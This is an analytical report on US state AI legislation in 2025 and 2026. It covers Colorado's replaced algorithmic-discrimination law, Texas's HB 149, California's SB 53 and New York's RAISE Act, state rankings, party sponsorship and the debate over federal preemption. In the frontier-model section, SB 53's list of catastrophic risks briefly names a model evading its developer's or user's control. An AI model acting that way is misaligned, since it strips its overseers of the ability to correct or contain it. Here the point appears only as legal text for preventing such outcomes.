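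About 11% of the 210 bills FPF counted dealt with high-risk AI and automated decisions. Only five of these got beyond one chamber, and 19 never moved past introduction. Close copies of Colorado's law died in committee in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland, according to Dawson and colleagues.

Virginia's HB 2094 came closest to becoming law. The legislature passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad bill on high-risk AI systems. The Senate passed a much shorter version that focused on transparency, but the House did not pass it. A bill with the same number had also failed in 2024.

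Industry groups and free-market advocates argued that laws like Colorado's would stifle innovation and make US companies less competitive. Critics also compared the bills to the European Union's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that the Colorado and Virginia texts were much narrower and resembled the Act mostly in definitions and structure. Resemblance to the EU law is a weak objection, since Texas and Montana, both Republican-led, adopted limits on government AI that resemble the EU's list of prohibited practices. The concern about the burden on businesses is harder to dismiss, since even the original sponsor of Colorado's law proposed cutting deployers' duties substantially.

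Some rules on automated decisions did pass as amendments to existing laws. Connecticut's SB 1295 expands the state's privacy law, which had let people opt out of profiling only for fully automated decisions. The opt-out now covers any automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and people can contest some of the results. Companies must assess the impact of profiling systems that make significant decisions. MultiState's November list does not include this law either.

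Employment bills also fared badly. Dawson and colleagues describe an Illinois bill that would have required employers to tell applicants when they used AI in interviews and hiring decisions, and similar notice rules in Pennsylvania. California's legislature passed SB 7, on employers' use of automated decision systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Dawson and colleagues report that governors had signed six of 13 employment bills by June 27, but they don't name the six. None of MultiState's 26 laws is on employment, and the only employment laws on the Future of Privacy Forum's list are New York City's from 2023 and Illinois's HB 3773 from 2024. Some of the six may concern public employees or job training, but the figure is more likely an error, like the same tracker's count of no laws on sexual deepfakes. It is safer to assume that no state enacted a significant law on private employers'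 use of AI in 2025.

### Colorado's delay and replacement law

Colorado's law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In the August 2025 special session, legislators could not agree on how to scale it back, so they only postponed it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) gives the new date as June 30, 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the delay was meant to leave time for changes in the regular session beginning in January 2026.

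On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the law. The company argued, among other constitutional claims, that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' answers to fit the state's views, according to The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law. Three days later, a magistrate judge halted enforcement.

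The legislature then replaced the 2024 law before it could take effect. Senators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, both chambers passed it by large majorities, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

The new duties begin on January 1, 2027. As the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains, they apply to technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care:

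- Developers must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.
- Deployers must notify people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, explain the part it played.
- People can have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a meaningful human review.

The replacement relies on notice, review and existing discrimination law instead of a separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, companies get 60 days to fix it before the state can sue.

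Colorado's law still covers a lot of software, because a tool doesn't have to make the decision itself. California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect the same day, apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They also exempt many smaller companies, while Colorado's law has no general exemption based on size.

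Businesses are still asking for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to wait at least 12 months after publishing its final rules. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

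### What Texas kept for private companies

The provisions for companies that remain in Texas's HB 149 are mainly prohibitions. Companies may not develop or deploy AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, to infringe constitutional rights, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Patients must also be told when AI is used in their health care services or treatment.

The discrimination rule is much weaker than the one Colorado passed in 2024 because it requires intent. A "disparate impact", meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough to prove intent. An employer whose hiring software rejects more women than men would not break the law for that reason alone.

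The attorney general can demand information from companies before filing a case. A company has a defense if it fixes the violation and otherwise follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks. The law also creates a 36-month "sandbox", a program that lets companies test AI systems under state supervision.

### Frontier models

About six of FPF's 210 bills (2.9%) dealt with frontier models. Two became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both are meant to prevent catastrophes rather than unfair decisions about individuals.

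AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

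- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

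Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it every year. Normally every three months, they must send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to these large developers, so smaller ones face none if they fail to meet its reporting duties.

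New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and its threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The technology industry had also pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

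| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
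| Employee whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

Summaries of these laws give different casualty thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum puts SB 53's threshold at more than 100 people, but the statute sets it at more than 50. The higher number probably comes from the original RAISE Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared with SB 53 before the amendments. New York has since adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, so its threshold should now also be more than 50.

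## Which states enacted the most, and how 2025 differed from 2024

California enacted the most AI laws in 2025, followed by Texas. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts 20 laws in California, 12 in Texas and 10 in New York, out of 150 nationwide. It counts only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

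The University of Florida's Public Utility Center used NCSL data to list the states that passed the most bills in each of the five largest subjects. Adding up those lists also puts California first and Texas second. The totals are minimums because a state's bills on a subject are counted only if it was among the leaders on that subject.

| State | Laws in 2025, Stanford HAI | Bills passed in five subjects, Public Utility Center |
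|---|---|---|
| California | 20 | at least 18 |
| Texas | 12 | at least 11 |
| New York | 10 | at least 2 |
| Montana | 8 or fewer | at least 6 |
| Louisiana | 6 or fewer | at least 5 |
| New Mexico | 6 or fewer | at least 5 |
| North Dakota | 12 or fewer | at least 5 |
| Nevada | 4 or fewer | at least 5 |

The "or fewer" figures are Stanford HAI's totals for 2016 to 2025, so they are upper limits for 2025 alone. Nevada's two figures conflict because the sources define an AI bill differently. Stanford HAI also seems to have missed some laws that meet its own rule. It reports that Rhode Island had never enacted an AI law, but Lattof lists the state's H 5985, which adds "artificial intelligence" to a legal definition, among the successful bills of 2025. A few omissions like this would not change which two states rank highest.

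MultiState also ranks states by number of AI measures, with 38 in California, 16 in Texas, 15 each in Illinois and New York, and 14 in Utah. These counts cover several years and include regulations and executive orders, so they do not show how the states ranked in 2025.

AI laws were also widely spread beyond the top few states. The NYU team counted 46 states that enacted at least one in 2025 (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

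### Early and late signatures

Dawson and colleagues found that Texas had passed more AI bills than any other state by June 27. Most of Texas's AI laws had become final a week earlier, but California's legislature was still in session. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* lists six California laws under its heading for developers, dated September 29 to October 13. The NYU count rose from 121 laws on July 1 to 159 at the end of the year, and California probably accounts for much of the increase.

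New York introduced the most bills. It led in three of the Public Utility Center's five subjects, with 30 of the 223 bills on public-sector governance and 22 of the 91 on transparency and labeling among them. *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that New York considered 76 bills across the five subjects and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. New York's total overstates the number of separate proposals because it includes companion bills, but that can't explain the whole difference between the two states.

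Texas passed more than 25% of its AI bills, which is more than double the national rate. Dawson and colleagues remark that Texas failed to pass a high percentage of its bills, but so did every other state with many AI bills.

### Party sponsorship

Democrats introduced 173 of the 260 bills in the Brookings tracker (67%), Republicans introduced 84 (32%), and three had sponsors from both parties. Ballotpedia found 106 bipartisan bills on deepfakes alone, so the Brookings figures probably cover only lead sponsors. In Babwah Brennen's figures, counting only primary sponsors lowers the bipartisan share of AI laws enacted in 2025 from 32% to 11%.

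Republican bills were more likely to pass. In the Future of Privacy Forum's narrower set, Gluck and colleagues found that Republicans were the primary sponsors of 24.8% of the bills introduced and 40.5% of those enacted. The relative success rate follows from these shares:

(40.5 / 24.8) / (59.5 / 75.2) ≈ 2.1

A Republican bill was therefore about twice as likely to pass as a Democratic one. Before California's legislature passed its bills, Republicans had sponsored nearly 75% of the enacted measures. All nine bills awaiting a signature in October had Democratic sponsors, and eight were Californian. Three of those eight never became law, so the final Republican share was slightly above 40.5%.

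Subject matter explains some of the gap. Government oversight and strategy, which includes task forces and investment programs, made up 43% of the Republican bills and 27% of the Democratic ones. These bills tend to meet less industry resistance. Democrats more often proposed rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. Another likely reason is that many Democratic bills came from New York, where few bills of any kind passed, or from legislators in the minority in Republican states. The published shares don't separate these effects, so they are weak evidence that Republicans were better at passing comparable bills.

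### Growth from 2024 to 2025

MultiState's data allow the best comparison, since the firm used one broad definition for both years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with AI bills | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| Bills introduced | 635 | 1,208 | +90% |
| Laws enacted | 99 | 144 | +45% |
| Enactment rate | 15.6% | 11.9% | −3.7 points |

Introductions grew twice as fast as laws. The firm had tracked fewer than 200 bills in 2023.

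Much of the growth in laws from 2024 to 2025 came from Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota. These states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they added to the 2025 total but not to the 2024 one.

MultiState doesn't break down its total by state, but the two rankings above give a rough idea of how many laws to subtract. The Public Utility Center's minimums for the four states add up to 27. Stanford HAI's figures, which are 12 for Texas in 2025 and ten-year totals for the other three, add up to 36. Subtracting these from 144 leaves 108 to 117 laws, compared with 99 in 2024, which implies growth of roughly 9% to 18% in the states that met in both years. The true figure could fall outside this range because MultiState's definition is wider than the other two, but it is very unlikely to be close to 45%.

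The growth in introductions depends less on Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota. Texas had 41 of the 563 bills in the Public Utility Center's five subjects, or 7.3%. The same share of MultiState's total would be about 88 bills. Even if the other three states each introduced as many as Texas, which is far more than one would expect from smaller states, removing all four would leave about 856 bills, 35% more than in 2024. The actual increase without these states was probably well above 35%.

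The enactment rate also fell, whether or not the four states are included. Even the most favorable combination of counts, 117 laws from 856 bills, gives 13.7% for 2025, compared with 15.6% for 2024. Part of the drop may come from two-year sessions. Most states began one in 2025, and many of that year's bills were still pending at year's end, while some of the 2024 laws may have begun as bills filed in 2023.

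Babwah Brennen and colleagues found that states passed 345 technology laws across eight subjects, including AI, in 2025, also 45% more than the year before. That fits the idea that a fuller legislative calendar raised the totals generally, although AI laws are a large part of the 345. Some states that meet every year, such as North Carolina and Oregon, still have shorter sessions in even-numbered years.

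### Changes in subject matter

Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but no other state did so in 2025. Dozens of such bills failed, which Babwah Brennen and colleagues call one of the year's most notable and surprising developments, given that comprehensive privacy laws had spread from state to state. Gluck and colleagues report that fewer of the laws that did pass required companies to assess the impact of their systems or maintain a risk management policy, and more required companies to tell people about the use of AI.

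Election deepfakes became less prominent after the 2024 vote. Sixteen states approved bills on them in 2024, while seven passed their first such law in 2025. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the 2024 count may include states that already had such a law. Legislators focused more on chatbots and frontier models in 2025, and California and New York enacted the first state laws on frontier models.

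Health bills followed the same pattern as AI bills overall, but more sharply. Lattof found 15 in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 168 in 2025. Successful bills rose only from 15 to 25 between 2024 and 2025, so the success rate fell from 23% to 15%. The successful bills also became more specific. In 2024 they often created study groups, such as Florida's Health Care Innovation Council, or set general standards of fairness and transparency. Several of the 2025 laws specify who must review an insurance denial or what a chatbot may call itself.

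### Did federal politics cause the changes?

Babwah Brennen and colleagues argue that the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programs partly explains why legislators moved away from regulating algorithmic discrimination. They also think a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws prompted Democratic states to pass stronger rules, including New York's RAISE Act.

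The first explanation is plausible for Republican states, where a bill on discrimination became harder to support. It is weaker for Democratic states, since Connecticut's broad bill failed in 2024, before the administration took office. The industry objections that Gluck and colleagues describe fit more of the cases, but both explanations could be true.

The timing gives the second explanation some support. Republican senators tried to put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1. But interest in such laws predated the moratorium proposal. Dawson and colleagues note that California's governor had vetoed a comprehensive AI bill before the state turned to narrower ones. An expert report that he commissioned recommended safety, transparency and whistleblower rules in June 2025, and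 SB 53 includes all three. The moratorium proposal may have added urgency, but it probably did not start either state's effort.

### The patchwork dispute

After the moratorium failed, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. According to Stanford HAI, it directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers overly burdensome. It also tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. That funding includes broadband grants, according to Babwah Brennen. The order leaves some subjects to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

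An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the administration also wants Congress to act. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a single federal standard that would replace state rules. Its main argument is that companies face a "patchwork" of conflicting laws, which slows innovation and endangers national security. Hayden quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who described states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills.

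In a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden replies that most of these bills never become law and most of the laws don't regulate AI companies. Hayden examined 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33 (12%), from 12 states, have rules specifically for developers or deployers. Hayden also sees a growing consensus, because the same concerns about safety, transparency and accountability appear in state after state. Hayden does not oppose a federal standard but prefers one that lets states give children and consumers stronger protection.

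The figure of 33 is probably too low. In the November report that Hayden cites, MultiState counted 26 such laws for 2025 alone, which would leave seven for the two earlier years. But at least eight laws from 2024 could qualify: Colorado's and Utah's AI acts, an Illinois law on employers, and five California laws on content markers, training data, health insurers, health facilities and social media platforms. Even twice that figure of 33 would be a small fraction of 1,200.

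A count of laws also doesn't show whether they conflict. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from a group that represents startups, argues that the problem is inconsistency rather than any single rule, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, points to differences in definitions and enforcement.

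This objection is strongest for chatbots, because the 2025 laws cover different products and let different parties enforce them. It is weaker for frontier models, where New York's amended law largely matches California's. For most other AI products, there were too few state rules in 2025 to conflict. The 1,200 bills Sacks cited are therefore poor evidence of a patchwork, but companies that run chatbots in several states did have a problem, and it grew in 2026.

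### What continued in 2026

MultiState's tracker had reached 1,561 bills in 45 states by March 2026, according to a copy of its text on Longterm Wiki (2026). That was already 29% more than in all of 2025, even though four states had no regular session. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported more than 800 bills from 44 states and Washington, D.C., by March 20 on NCSL's list, which is usually shorter than MultiState's.

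Babwah Brennen counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025, and suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting. The legislative calendar explains part of the fall, because four states had no regular session in 2026. If those four supplied 27 to 36 of the 121 laws, the other states had enacted only 85 to 94 by July 2025, and their total rose by 16% to 28% in 2026. The number of states with new laws fell by ten, and these four account for up to four of that drop. Ten of the states without a law by July were still in session.

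Babwah Brennen found no clear sign that federal pressure affected one party's states more than the other's. By July, 61% of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of the states where Democrats held all three. States without a new law had more broadband money at stake on average, but that difference would reverse once California passed one, as it was expected to.

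The shift toward narrower laws continued:

- **Chatbots** became the most active subject. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and had enacted 14 by July, eight of them in states under full Republican control. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found significant differences in which products the laws cover and what they require.
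- **Health insurance** remained a concern in both parties. States enacted at least six laws restricting insurers' use of AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington.
- **Frontier models** remained a subject for Democratic states. Illinois joined California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and its law adds independent audits. Connecticut adopted only the protections for whistleblowers.
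- **Algorithmic discrimination** lost its only broad state law when Colorado replaced its 2024 act.

Data centers received more attention than in 2025. States had enacted 28 laws on them by July, only one more than a year earlier, but many of the new laws protect electricity customers or require disclosures, whereas earlier laws mostly granted tax breaks. Trump's order leaves both child safety and data centers to the states. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have encouraged legislators, but that both subjects would have drawn a lot of attention anyway.
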